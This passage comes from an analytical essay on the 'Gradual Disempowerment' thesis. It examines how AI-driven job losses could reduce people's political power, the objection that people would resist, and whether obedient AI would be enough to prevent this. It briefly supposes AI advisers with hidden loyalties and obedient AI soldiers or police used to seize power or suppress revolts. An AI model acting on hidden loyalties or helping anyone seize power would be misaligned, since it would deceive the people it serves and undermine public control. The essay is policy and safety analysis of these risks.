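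So the companies seem to have had more influence over the content of the laws than over whether they passed. A law that companies support can still be useful, because a careful company benefits from a rule that also binds its competitors. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. But a fine of $1 million is trivial for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year. Firms that support transparency may also still fight a law that would make them stop training a model.

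China also has binding rules. In July 2026, new rules on humanlike AI services led ByteDance and Alibaba to plan to disable some products, the South China Morning Post reported. This shows that a state can control its AI companies, but Chinese citizens cannot change the rules through elections.

### Losses that feed each other

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions can use their influence over each other against people. People usually expect this influence to correct institutions, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that grows by replacing workers with AI can likewise spend its profits on lobbying against rules that protect workers, then grow faster because the rules are weak.

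Culture, meaning people's beliefs, values and art, also affects the economy and the state. In the past, a movement that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed nearly everyone who believed it. Voters who get their news and advice from AI may also find it harder to agree that they are losing control.

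Government payments can replace people's lost wages but still leave them with less political power. Suppose the government taxes the insurer and its AI suppliers, and gives the money to the claims staff who lost their jobs. The staff can pay their rent, but they now depend for their income on a government they used to fund. This gives the government power over them just as they have lost the power to withhold their work. A constitutional right to the payments would help, provided that the courts remained independent.

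None of this means that a small loss must become total. Suppose people lose $E$ points of economic influence. Each point costs them $a$ points of political influence, and each point of political influence they lose costs them $b$ further points of economic influence. If $ab$ is less than 1, the total economic loss is

$$E\left(1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{E}{1-ab}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points grows to about 13 and stops. If both are 0.9, it grows to about 53. If $ab$ is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a good case that $a$ and $b$ are above zero, but its conclusion requires them to be large, and nobody has measured them.

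### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as passive. New technology has often met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine breakers did.

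He also doubts that the loss of control would be worldwide. The EU, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and meet different opposition. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, possibly long before it exists. That expectation could prevent superhuman AI from arriving if enough frightened voters forced governments to stop it.

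In the formula, resistance lowers $a$ or $b$. Suppose both are 0.9, but protests and new laws undo half of each political loss. Then $a$ falls to 0.45, and the total economic loss falls from 53 points to about 17. Resistance can therefore matter by weakening the connection between economic and political power, even if it doesn't defeat the AI industry.

*Gradual Disempowerment* portrays people as less passive than Jedlička claims. It discusses regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that favour human control. It also offers two answers to his objection: an automated police force could stop a revolt, and countries that limit AI may fall behind countries that don't. The first applies only once the police are automated. Until then, people can still strike, vote and protest, though they may not yet see much reason to. The second applies earlier, and an international agreement would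 be the obvious way to deal with this competition.

Jedlička concedes that the machine breakers had little lasting success and that a government that suppresses a revolt may end up stronger. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any upheaval, and that some paths might still end with people losing power. He doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. His critique is therefore a strong reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly and uniformly, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep it. Violent conflict might even speed up the loss of control, because a frightened government would have more reason to automate its police.

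### Whether faithful AI would be enough

If researchers solved alignment in the narrow sense, so that every AI system did what its user wanted, hidden loyalties would disappear and an official could trust her AI adviser. Citizens could ask their AI systems to read a 2,000-page bill, explain who benefits from it and write to their representatives. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself suggests developing AI delegates that can argue for people's interests as fast as other AI systems argue against them.

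But the insurer's AI would also be faithful to the insurer, which wants weaker rules. If the insurer can afford a thousand times as much computing power as the customers it cheated, its AI can draft more amendments, find more loopholes and contact more voters. The customers would still lose even though every AI was doing its job, which is why *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning individual systems is not enough.

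Perfectly obedient AI soldiers would make a coup easier, since they would do whatever their general ordered. AI that served its users within the law and refused to help anyone seize power would be much safer. But someone would have to decide which orders were lawful, and a ruler who had captured the courts could have them approve his own.

Faithful AI would help most if people received it while they still had political power. They could use it to notice what they were losing and organise against it, as Shulman argued about the economy. Drago and Laine hope for better tools for cooperation but expect AI to replace workers before these tools and the institutions to use them are ready. Drago and Laine also want AI to help ordinary people earn money and challenge those in power, so that governments and companies continue to need them. That would preserve some of their dependence on people, but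 only while a person working with AI could do something valuable that AI couldn't do more cheaply alone.
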